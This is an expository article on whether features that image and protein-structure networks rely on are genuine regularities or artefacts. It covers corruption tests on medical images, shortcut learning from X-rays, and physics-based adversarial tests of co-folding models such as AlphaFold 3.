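Blurring or brightening every picture leaves the link between cats and one camera's noise in place, so the corrupted images can't replace the third camera in the example of the cats and dogs. An artefact can still predict the label in corrupted images, and the corruption can also make a genuine feature useless for prediction.

Suppose that a change in brightness raises each of the 10,000 weak coordinates by 0.04. Their average then has mean 0.06 for cats and 0.02 for dogs, instead of 0.02 and $-0.02$. A classifier that uses the sign of the average now labels almost every picture a cat. It classifies nearly all the cats correctly but only 2.3% of the dogs, so its balanced accuracy falls from 97.7% to 51.1%. The drop is the same whether the original difference between cats and dogs came from their fur or from the cameras.

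The brightened pictures still contain all the information, and moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to 0.04 restores 97.7% accuracy. Researchers can check for a misplaced threshold with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a random member of a class a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the AUC stays at 0.998 even though accuracy collapses. Mouton and colleagues found the same overall pattern in the AUC as in balanced accuracy, so misplaced thresholds are unlikely to explain all of their result.

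Some corruptions do destroy information, regardless of its source. Blur would remove a fine texture that distinguishes a tumour from healthy tissue as readily as it would remove scanner noise.

The hardened networks may also have an advantage unrelated to the origin of their features. Adversarial training teaches a network to give nearly the same answer after any small change to the pixels. Speckle noise and JPEG compression make many such changes. This could help with the retinal scans in particular, but it is a weaker explanation for the tissue slides, whose corruptions include no added noise.

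An ordinary network can also learn to classify corrupted images. When Di Salvo and colleagues trained a different network on corrupted copies of the tissue slides, its AUC on the corrupted test images rose from 0.925 to 0.997. It reached 0.957 even on kinds of corruption left out of its training. The network had scored lower before because its original training had not prepared it for such images. Mouton and colleagues did not train their networks on these corruptions, and they acknowledge that doing so might narrow the gap.

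They also acknowledge that they did not test larger images or images from independent sources. A tissue image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as theirs, and shrinking it to their size averages away much of the fine detail that might contain both scanner noise and subtle signs of disease. Their experiments are good evidence that useful non-robust features exist in medical images and that networks using them often fail when image quality changes, but poor evidence on whether the features are artefacts.

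### Features that help on one picture and mislead on another

The 12-point drop that hardening caused on the tissue slides is a net figure. The lost features may have helped the network with many images and caused errors on others. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both outcomes on 50,000 unattacked ImageNet photographs.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with a hardened one. The ordinary network correctly classified 5,002 photographs that the hardened one got wrong, while the reverse was true of 2,140. The hardened network was therefore right about 2,862 fewer photographs overall, which lowered its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute the ordinary network's errors on the 2,140 photographs to "natural jammers", non-robust features that point towards the wrong class in an unaltered picture.

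To test this, they filtered the photographs by frequency. A Fourier transform turns a picture into a sum of waves, in which the slow waves carry broad shapes and the fast ones carry fine detail. If $\mathcal F$ is the transform and $M_r$ a mask that keeps only waves with a frequency below $r$, the filtered picture is

$$\tilde x_r=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(M_r\cdot\mathcal F(x)\big).$$

After the fine detail was removed, the ordinary network was right about 31.8% of the photographs in the jammed group, all of which it had previously got wrong. A somewhat stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only the ordinary network had got right. This fits an earlier finding by Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in Communications of the ACM, that removing high frequencies made networks less accurate overall. Fine detail helps networks classify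 more photographs than it causes them to misclassify.

The misleading detail rarely caused the mistake outside its original picture. When Zhang and colleagues added it to photographs that both networks had classified correctly, the ordinary network repeated the mistake in only 0.17% of cases. When they put the detail back into its original picture, the mistake returned 99.9% of the time.

Their way of choosing photographs may exaggerate the effect of filtering. They selected one group because the ordinary network got every picture in it wrong, so any change in its borderline answers can only raise its score there, while such a change can only lower its score in the group it got entirely right. Cropping 2% from the photographs moved 738 of the 2,140 out of the jammed group and 873 others into it, as expected if many were borderline. Comparing two ordinary networks that differ only in their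 random starts would show how much of the recovery comes from changes in borderline answers.

The jammed photographs also varied with the network. For two different architectures, typically less than 15% of the photographs in either jammed group were in both. If the misleading patterns were artefacts of the photographs that any network would pick up, the groups should overlap more. Many jammers therefore look more like network faults, or at least like products of one design. The proportions may differ for medical images, but a hospital comparing an ordinary network with a hardened one should measure the difference in accuracy and also count the disagreements in both directions.

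### Colour and compression in the tissue slides

Finding the source of a feature requires interventions that target specific possible sources. The tissue slides have some obvious candidates. They come from NCT-CRC-HE, a public dataset of bowel tissue in nine classes. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) examined this dataset for traces of image processing.

Ignatov and Malivenko trained a simple classifier on just three numbers per image, the average red, green and blue values. On tissue from patients who were not in the training set, it achieved a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, while a classifier that received the full distribution of colours, but not their locations in the image, scored 76.2%.

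Some of this may be genuine, since tissues can take up a stain differently. But the dataset's creators had adjusted the colours of every image to remove differences between laboratories, and Ignatov and Malivenko found that the adjustment had gone wrong in places, with the blue oversaturated in almost half the test images of the debris class. They also found that JPEG compression differed between classes, and was severe in many images of fat but much milder in those of normal bowel lining. A network could use such traces to recognise a class without learning anything about cells. *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* (Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the measurements of colour and image quality.

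We can only infer how much of this reached Mouton and colleagues' networks. JPEG compresses images in blocks of eight by eight pixels, so shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels reduces each block to little more than one pixel. The block pattern would mostly disappear, but the average colours would remain. A network that relied on those colours would do badly when a corruption changed brightness or saturation, which may partly explain why the ordinary network fell to 24.89%. Slides that another laboratory had stained and saved in its own way would be a better test than attacks or simulated faults.

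### Recorded race in chest X-rays

In two well-known cases, researchers looked for the source of a pattern that doctors cannot see. Their evidence comes from filtering images, masking parts of them, using images from different hospitals and testing what else a network can predict from the same image. Neither case relies on adversarial attacks.

In the first case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. The result is more puzzling because the researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. The table gives AUCs for identifying Black patients from chest X-rays or from other information about the same patients.

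| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-rays from the collection used for training | 0.94–0.99 |
| X-rays from another collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and build, without the X-ray | 0.64–0.65 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |

None of the obvious explanations was nearly as accurate a predictor as the X-rays. But diagnoses may have mattered more than they appear to in the table, since a network trained on a set with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75.

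Gichoya and colleagues then tried to locate the information within the image. When they filtered out high frequencies, the networks did well until little more than a blur was left. When they filtered out low frequencies instead, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. They also divided each image into nine patches. Removing any one patch made little difference, and a single patch was usually almost as good as the whole image. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72, but none of these changes removed the signal. It also persisted when they trained networks on images from one machine or one hospital.

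A pattern that persists through all these changes looks like a genuine regularity in patients' bodies. Gichoya and colleagues inferred that the networks were not relying on local differences in how hospitals imaged patients of different races. But they said they could not isolate any feature responsible for the networks' predictions, and they did not claim to have found such a regularity.

Later research casts doubt on that inference. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite studies which found that technical settings contribute a good deal to the prediction of race, especially the view position (whether the X-rays enter through the patient's chest or back). Another study they cite predicted race from the distribution of grey levels alone, with all anatomical information removed.

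View position is an example of an artefact that can persist from one hospital to another. Patients who can stand usually have the X-ray taken from behind, while those too ill to stand have it taken from the front, often in bed. If patients of one race are more often too ill to stand when they reach hospital, the view helps to predict race wherever hospitals follow this practice, even if staff use a single machine for both views. The pattern is a fact about illness and medical care, but someone studying anatomy should treat it as an artefact. To test for it, researchers need to compare patients whose X-rays show the same view, since adding another hospital with the same practice would not help.

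Testing networks at hospitals excluded from training was more informative with ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Race was harder to predict, and performance on it did not carry over well to those institutions. The heart is known to differ with age and sex, whereas standard ultrasound measurements hardly differ between races. The experiments suggested that the networks were predicting race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

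### Whether a diagnostic network uses what it could read

A network trained to diagnose disease may never use the information that a network trained to predict race would pick up. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, froze the part that extracts features, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from those features. The classifier's AUC was only 0.639, far below that of networks trained on race from the start. Sutariya and Petersen also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in the features of diagnostic networks as in those of a network trained on ordinary photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose had added little information about race.

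Sutariya and Petersen then changed the images in two ways. Masking blacked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, while cropping cut the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs. They tested the networks on X-rays from a second hospital.

| Images | AUC for race | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 |

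Cropping removed some of the information about race and barely worsened diagnosis. Masking removed more but also made diagnosis worse. Neither changed the prediction of race much on test images from the original hospital, so testing only there would have missed the effect. At the second hospital, the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell slightly, from 0.078 with whole images to 0.068 with cropped ones. At the original hospital, the gap increased slightly.

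Masking can also miss mistakes. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports that performance on masked chest X-rays clearly showed that networks relied on irrelevant parts of the images. Performance gave no such sign with eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. However, a network may also rely on the wrong feature within the right part of an image, and masking the area around that part would not reveal this.

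### Beer drinking from knee X-rays

In the second case, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose a deliberately absurd task. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of arthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, both better than chance. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers' view that the networks were nevertheless "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

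To find out what the networks might be using, the researchers had them predict other things from the same X-rays. ZME Science reports that the networks predicted the clinic where the X-ray was taken with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%. They could also predict the year of the X-ray. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), the same group (Koback, Hill and colleagues) had predicted the clinic with over 95% accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinics.

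A little arithmetic shows how far the clinic alone could take a network. Suppose that there are two clinics of equal size, and that 70% of patients avoid beer at the first and 30% at the second. A network that recognises only the clinic gives every patient at the first the higher score. If we pick one patient who avoids beer and one who drinks it, the first has the higher score with probability $0.7\times0.7=0.49$, and the two tie with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

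$$0.49+\tfrac12\times0.42=0.70,$$

close to the real result for beer, without any information about knees. Within either clinic the AUC would be 0.5, and at a third clinic the network would have nothing to go on. Calculating the AUC separately for each clinic would therefore expose this shortcut.

It would not expose all of them. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes attempts to remove such clues as only marginally successful. Hill said that when the researchers prevented a network from learning one clue, it learned another that it had not used before. If a pattern survives the removal of one suspected clue, that is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is genuine.

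The networks can predict the clinic, but this does not prove that they used the clinic to predict beer drinking. Health Imaging quotes the researchers as cautioning that their tests establish only "potential". Some of the prediction could rest on anatomy. If more men than women in the study drank beer, a network that recognised men's knees would predict beer drinking better than chance, and might continue to do so at new clinics. This would be a genuine regularity about sex, bones and drinking habits, but it would not mean that beer changes the knee. Testing men and women separately would help to distinguish these two explanations.

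People know enough about knees to find the claim about beer absurd, but they would have no such reason to doubt a network that predicted which patients would later need surgery. Koback and colleagues point out that recognising the clinic could be a shortcut there too, because outcomes also differ between the clinics.

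## Protein structure: attacks built from known physics

Common sense was enough to reject the claim about beer and knees. Chemists studying proteins can be more exact, because physics often determines how the right answer changes when the input changes. They therefore don't need a panel of people to supply the new answer when they use invariance-based attacks, in which the right answer changes but the network's does not.

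A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. Each of the twenty common kinds of residue has a side chain with its own size, charge and attraction to water. Many proteins have a pocket that holds a smaller molecule, called a ligand. Most drugs are ligands, so drug developers want to know how a candidate would sit in its target's pocket. Researchers usually find out by X-ray crystallography and deposit the structure in the public Protein Data Bank.

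### How AlphaFold 3 builds a complex

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, and similar "co-folding" models predict the shape of a protein and the position of its ligand together. The user supplies the protein's amino acid sequence and a description of the ligand's atoms and bonds. The program then searches databases for related proteins and aligns their sequences. If two positions tend to change together across these proteins, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a compensating change at the other. The program may also use known structures of related proteins as templates.

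A diffusion network then starts with every atom in a random place and repeatedly estimates where the atoms belong. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, gives the rule that Boltz-2, an openly available model of this type, uses to move them. Without its random rotations, added noise and scaling constant, the rule is

$$x_{j+1}=x_j+\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{j+1}}{\sigma_j}\right)\big(D(x_j)-x_j\big),$$

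where $x_j$ is the list of atom positions at step $j$, $\sigma_j$ is the noise level and $D(x_j)$ is the network's current estimate of the finished structure. If the noise level falls from 10 to 9, every atom moves a tenth of the way to its estimated place. At the last step the noise level falls to zero and the atoms move the whole way. Another part of the model estimates how accurate the result is.

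This rule doesn't calculate any forces. The network learns $D$ from structures in the Protein Data Bank. Those structures follow physical laws, so the network might learn to approximate the physics to predict them. It might also learn to recognise which known complex a new one resembles.

Both would produce good test scores. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand atoms' predicted and measured positions is within 2 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). On a standard test, about 81% of AlphaFold 3's predictions were correct, compared with 38% for the best earlier program that also had to find the pocket by itself.

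### Destroying the pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) attacked AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their first target was CDK2, an enzyme whose pocket holds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged side chains anchor it. The models' training data included the structure of CDK2 bound to ATP.

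They replaced the eleven residues whose side chains touch ATP in three ways:

- with glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom, which removes the side-chain contacts and leaves the pocket empty
- with phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings should fill the pocket
- with residues as unlike the originals as possible.

For the last version they used the Miyata distance between two amino acids,

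$$d=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta p}{\sigma_p}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta v}{\sigma_v}\right)^2},$$

where $\Delta p$ is the difference in polarity, $\Delta v$ the difference in volume, and $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$ the standard deviations of those differences. The small residue alanine became bulky tryptophan, for example, and the large, positively charged lysine became glycine.

With glycine, all four models left ATP in essentially the same position. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but still favoured the pocket. With dissimilar residues, the models put ATP in the original pocket, and in several predictions its atoms overlapped with the protein's. Boltz-1 and Chai-1 responded somewhat to the new residues by stacking ATP's flat ring system against one of the new tryptophans, which is a physically favourable arrangement.

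The results were similar for MEK1, an enzyme whose structure was not in the training data, so memory of one structure can't explain them. Three of the models placed MEK1's inhibitor correctly and kept it there through all three disruptions, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the natural protein. But MEK1 is a kinase, like CDK2, and the inhibitor occupies its ATP pocket, so the models could have relied on its resemblance to other kinases.

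Masters and colleagues checked what physics predicts by simulating the motion of the atoms with funnel metadynamics. This method adds artificial energy that makes the ligand more likely to leave the pocket and return, then corrects for the added energy to estimate how often the ligand would be bound.

| Complex | Probability of being bound |
|---|---|
| CDK2 and ATP, natural pocket | 0.61 |
| Pocket residues replaced by glycine | 0.42 |
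| Pocket residues replaced by phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Pocket residues replaced by dissimilar ones | 0.00 |
| Glucose dehydrogenase and glucose | 0.91 |
| Glucose with one methyl group | 0.81 |
| Glucose with two methyl groups | 0.06 |
| Glucose with three to six methyl groups | 0.00 |
| CDK2 and ATP with one to three positive charges | 0.00 |

The glycine attack is therefore much weaker than it looks. ATP still touches the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way into the pocket. At room temperature, where $kT$ is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, the two probabilities correspond to a difference in binding energy of only

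$$kT\,\ln\frac{0.61/0.39}{0.42/0.58}\approx 0.5\ \text{kilocalories per mole}.$$

A model that leaves ATP in the glycine pocket may well be right. The phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue attacks are better evidence, because ATP was never bound in the simulation of either.

### Changing the ligand

Masters and colleagues also changed the ligand while leaving the protein unchanged. Glucose binds to glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups. The researchers capped these groups one by one with methyl groups, which take up more room and cannot donate hydrogen bonds. As methyl groups were added, the sugar gradually moved out of the pocket in predictions from AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. Boltz-1 placed even the fully capped sugar close to the original site. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the pocket after the first methyl group was added, which Masters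 and colleagues describe as the expected response.

Their own simulation contradicts this, since glucose with one methyl group is still bound 81% of the time. The sugar should leave only from the second methyl group onwards. Chai-1 was therefore probably wrong at the first methyl group and the other three models right, so a model that reacts strongly to a change is not necessarily reacting to the physics.

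In another test, they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. With three groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 hardly moved it.

### Confident predictions on 285 complexes

Two or three proteins are a small sample, so Masters and colleagues repeated the pocket attacks with AlphaFold 3 on the 285 complexes of CASF-2016, a standard test set. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% had the ligand in its native position when the pocket was intact, and 42% to 52% did when the pocket was gone, depending on what replaced it.

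If these percentages describe the same complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept between 54% and 67% of the positions it had originally got right. The disruption therefore changed many predictions, which would be surprising if the model made no use of the pocket. The result also includes the glycine version, in which some ligands may really stay bound. Nobody simulated all 285 complexes, so the share of true errors is unknown.

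### What the reviewers objected to

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee pointed out that developers train co-folding models on pairs that are known to bind, so the models' failure to identify pairs that don't bind is unsurprising. This objection is serious because the models estimate where a ligand sits given that it binds, and they have no output for "does not bind". Classifiers that must label a meaningless pattern are in a similar position. Masters and colleagues note that the models could have put the ligand anywhere on the protein's surface, but if they have to put it somewhere, its original pocket may be a reasonable guess.

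A model's confidence score could still indicate that a prediction is unreliable. Another referee wanted to exclude every prediction with a confidence score below 90, because the scores for the altered complexes had fallen below that level. Masters and colleagues replied that about 80% of AlphaFold 3's predictions for the unaltered CASF complexes were correct, but fewer than 5% scored above 90. They also found that the share of unchanged positions varied little with confidence.

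The same referee thought the result was already known, since a few mutations barely change the alignment. CDK2 has 298 residues, so the attack altered under 4% of its sequence. If the alignment contains 1,000 relatives, changing one sequence shifts the frequency of an amino acid at any position by only a tenth of a percentage point. The network also receives the altered sequence, but the rest of its input still looks like that of an ordinary kinase. Masters and colleagues accepted that this helps explain the errors, but replied that alignments contain no information about how proteins evolved with drug-like ligands, and that Chai-1 made similar errors without an alignment.

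The researchers conceded that they had no experiments to confirm that the altered complexes fail to bind. Their evidence is the simulation, and their replies to the referees show why simpler physics calculations would not have been enough. In one energy calculation, ATP bound more strongly to the pocket full of phenylalanine than to the natural one ($-236$ against $-194$ kilojoules per mole). A docking program, which searches for the position with the best approximate energy, placed ATP within 2.3 ångströms of the tested position. Both methods start from physical formulas, but they approximate the physics crudely, and both failed. Failing an attack of this kind therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned no physics.

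### Attacks on the fold itself

The first attacks on folding models were sensitivity-based. Masters and colleagues describe earlier searches for substitutions that are common in evolution, and so should be harmless, but that greatly changed AlphaFold 2's predicted structure. These attacks rely on the assumption that the true structure stays the same, which is usually but not always correct. *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes* gives a measured counterexample, an enzyme in which one substitution rearranges the loops where its two halves meet.

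Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tried instead to ruin the fold. A shorter account with a nearly identical abstract, *Structural Memorization in AlphaFold*, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The researchers took 200 proteins whose structures became public after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff and replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 70% of the residues with the most disruptive alternatives, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-repelling one. They favoured positions near the middle of the sequence, which are more likely to lie in the protein's core.

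They compared each prediction with the model's own prediction for the unaltered protein, using the TM-score. For a protein of $L$ residues, with $d_i$ the distance between the two positions of residue $i$ after superimposing the structures, the score is

$$\mathrm{TM}=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2},\qquad d_0=1.24\sqrt[3]{L-15}-1.8 .$$

Identical structures score 1, and 0.5 is the usual threshold for having the same fold. With 40% of residues replaced, single-chain proteins still scored above 0.5 on average, and more than 40% of multi-chain complexes scored above 0.5. Most single-chain proteins also kept the same fold after 10% of their residues were deleted.

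"Unchanged" overstates the stability of these results. For a protein of 150 residues, $d_0$ is about 4.6 ångströms, so a prediction in which every residue had moved that far would still score 0.5. Finer details changed sooner. With 20% of the residues gone, about half of the contact surfaces between chains no longer matched the original prediction.

AlphaFold 3's average confidence fell only from 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced, still above the usual cut-off of 0.6. For single-chain proteins, confidence also correlated with how closely the protein's true structure resembled its best match in the older part of the Protein Data Bank ($r=0.39$), but not with how similar the two sequences were ($r=0.03$). Feldman and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence partly measures familiarity. They also report that AlphaFold 3 picks the best of its five candidate structures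 only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. A wrong choice lowered the TM-score by only 0.01 on average, so this matters less than it seems.

In their main experiment, Feldman and colleagues altered the protein's sequence but kept the original alignment, which is again an obvious possible explanation for the result. When they built new alignments from the altered sequences, the predictions changed slightly less. The search presumably still found the same family of natural relatives.

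ESMFold, which uses no alignment, was more sensitive than AlphaFold 3. Its predictions changed sharply between 20% and 40% replacement, while AlphaFold 3's changed gradually. For one protein with 40% of its residues replaced, AlphaFold 3's new prediction scored 0.75 against its old one and ESMFold's scored 0.29. This makes the alignment a plausible cause of AlphaFold 3's stability, though the two models also differ in design and training. ESMFold's sensitivity doesn't show that it models physics better, because it is less accurate on natural proteins and nobody has measured whether its new structures for the mutants are correct. Many of the mutants probably have no stable structure.

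Fold-switching proteins avoid part of this problem, because experiments have shown that they adopt two different folds. Feldman and colleagues mutated 15 of them at sites known to trigger the switch, and AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold until they had replaced 40% of the residues. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) attributes AlphaFold 2's successes with such proteins to memorised structures. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicted a fold that contradicted strong evidence in its input alignment. Another model, CFold, systematically failed when its training data lacked the alternative fold.

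### Mutants with measured structures

The best check on a predicted mutant is a crystal structure of the same mutant. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, collected 6,967 pairs of a natural protein and a version with one different residue, all with measured structures. Two crystals of the same protein also differ a little, so they divided the average difference between mutant and natural structures by the average difference among repeated structures of the natural protein:

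$$\tilde D=\frac{\bar D^{\text{mutant}}}{\bar D^{\text{repeat}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the mutation made no visible difference. The average was about 2 at the mutated residue and fell almost to 1 within 12 to 15 ångströms. Many mutations had no visible effect, so a model that always returned the natural structure would often be right.

Across all pairs, the change that AlphaFold 3 predicted at the mutated residue correlated at about 0.55 with the measured change, but for the mutations with the largest effects the correlation was only about 0.2. This drop can't be due only to the narrower range of cases, which often lowers correlations. The change in how much of the neighbourhood is exposed to water correlated at about 0.6 with the measured change, and this stayed nearly constant in the same subset. That exposure change can't be used for prediction, because calculating it requires the mutant's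 structure. Boltz-2 gave results similar to AlphaFold 3's, and AlphaFold 3 did worse on mutants whose exact sequences were missing from its training data.

These measurements support the attacks on the most important point, that the models respond too little to mutations that change the structure. But the models do respond somewhat. *AI-predicted protein deformation encodes energy landscape perturbation* (2023) found that the strain between AlphaFold's predictions for natural and mutant proteins tracked measured changes in stability almost as well as the leading specialised methods. The predictions evidently reflect something about the protein's energy, even if they miss large rearrangements.

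### Ligands that the models had not seen

If the models only retrieved old structures, they should do badly on new ligands. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. Mac1 is part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had measured the structures of 551 unpublished ligands in its pocket, of which 489 were clear enough to judge the predictions. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of them within 2 ångströms, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a physics-based docking program, placed 40%, even though it was given a measured structure of the pocket.

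That is a clear win for the co-folding models at the task they were built for. But up to 326 Mac1 ligands were already public when the models' training data ended, and most of the new ligands belonged to four families of related molecules. The models also missed changes in the protein's shape. In 20 complexes a loop swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned particular patterns of interaction rather than a deeper physics.

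The advantage disappeared when the methods had to distinguish molecules that bind from those that don't. Kim and colleagues used molecules that earlier docking studies had selected and tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. The table shows each method's AUC (random guessing would score 0.5).

| Target | DOCK3.7 score | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
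| σ₂ receptor | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the co-folding models, because docking had chosen most of the molecules. Still, AlphaFold 3's confidence scores performed close to chance for two of the three proteins. This fits the referee's point that the model predicts where a ligand binds, not whether it does. Boltz-2, which has a separate part trained to predict binding strength, did better.

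### Distance from the training data

Kim and colleagues found no meaningful link between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and a ligand's similarity to earlier ones, but Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) found a strong link in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They assembled 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, and compared each with the most similar complex in the training data. All four models became less accurate as that similarity fell.

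The two results differ mainly in how they measure similarity. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues multiplied the share of the pocket that two complexes have in common by how much their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features once in place. If two complexes share 90% of the pocket and their ligands overlap by 80%, the similarity is 72%. Two ligands can have different chemical structures and still sit in the same pocket in much the same way. All the Mac1 ligands share one pocket that was already well known, so few complexes in the set are far from the training data by the second measure.

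Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, also found no clear trend among 253 complexes of GPCRs, a large group of cell-surface receptors. They too measured the similarity of proteins and ligands separately. But their comparison of two models points towards memorisation. Boltz-2 was better than an earlier version of Boltz mainly on the 73 complexes that were added to its training data, and the difference on the other 180 was not significant. Physics-based docking corrected 45 of 84 predictions in which the earlier version had found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand. Most of the team work at Schrödinger, which makes the docking software.

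The overlapping atoms that Masters and colleagues saw are a separate problem. Škrinjar and colleagues report that Boltz-1x removes most such errors without retraining the network, by adding simple physical penalties while the atoms are moving into place. Accuracy still fell just as much with distance from the training data, so physically plausible structures are not evidence that a model has stopped relying on resemblance to that data.

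### A regularity with a limited domain

Resemblance is an excellent guide to structure among natural proteins, so this reliance on resemblance is not necessarily an artefact. Two natural proteins that share 60% of their residues almost always have the same fold, because they descend from a common ancestor and natural selection has removed most of the variants that failed to fold or work.

Whether a protein keeps its structure after many mutations depends heavily on selection. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that between 50% and 80% of all possible single mutations leave a protein's structure largely intact. If the effects are independent, the chance that ten random mutations leave it largely intact is between $0.5^{10}\approx0.1\%$ and $0.8^{10}\approx11\%$. Replacing 40% of a 200-residue protein takes 80 mutations, and even at the 80% rate the chance is $0.8^{80}$, less than one in 50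 million. Feldman and colleagues chose their mutations to be more disruptive than random ones. Their mutants also share 60% of their residues with a natural protein, but in this case that overlap is almost no evidence about the fold.

"Similar sequence, similar structure" is a genuine regularity among evolved proteins. It holds for proteins discovered after the models were trained, and it is not an artefact of any particular instrument or network. AlphaFold 3 can use it to predict the structures of natural variants, as in *AlphaFold 3 accurately models natural variants of Helicobacter pylori catalase KatA*, a study of an enzyme from a stomach bacterium. But the regularity does not extend to arbitrary mutants, which selection has not filtered. A claim that a pattern is genuine therefore has to specify the range of things it covers. An attack that moves the input outside that range can show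 where the regularity ends, but not that it is absent within the range.

The Protein Data Bank contains only proteins that fold and mostly ligands that bind, because both evolution and crystallographers have selected what is in it. Evolution's selection is part of the biology and will also have shaped the next natural protein that anyone discovers, so a rule that reflects it need not be an artefact, even if it fails elsewhere. Crystallographers' choices are a property of the dataset. They have solved many more structures with ligands in a receptor's main pocket than elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why Boltz often forces ligands that belong elsewhere into the main pocket. Boltz makes this error on natural receptors too, so it is better described as an artefact. Hasyim's finding that Boltz-2 produces physically reasonable movements but favours shapes close to known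 crystals may be another mixture of genuine features and artefacts.

The attacks on CDK2 can't show whether predicted ATP stays in a ruined pocket because evolved kinases bind ATP there or because the training data contain hardly any kinases with that pocket empty. Pseudokinases would make a better test. These natural relatives of kinases have lost the usual kinase activity, and some no longer bind ATP. To distinguish those from the pseudokinases that still bind it, a model would have to use more than family resemblance.

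Buckner speculated in 2020 that networks might predict how proteins fold from "interaction fingerprints", patterns too complex for people to perceive. The attacks suggest that many of the patterns co-folding models use identify the protein family more than the interaction. Some of these patterns may be surprisingly simple. Clore, Thole and colleagues (2026), in *Looking inside AlphaFold's black box*, found that AlphaFold's choice between the two folds of a fold-switching protein sometimes reduces to a linear classifier, which is a weighted sum. *Explaining how mutations affect AlphaFold predictions* likewise traces the choice to a few amino acids at particular positions.

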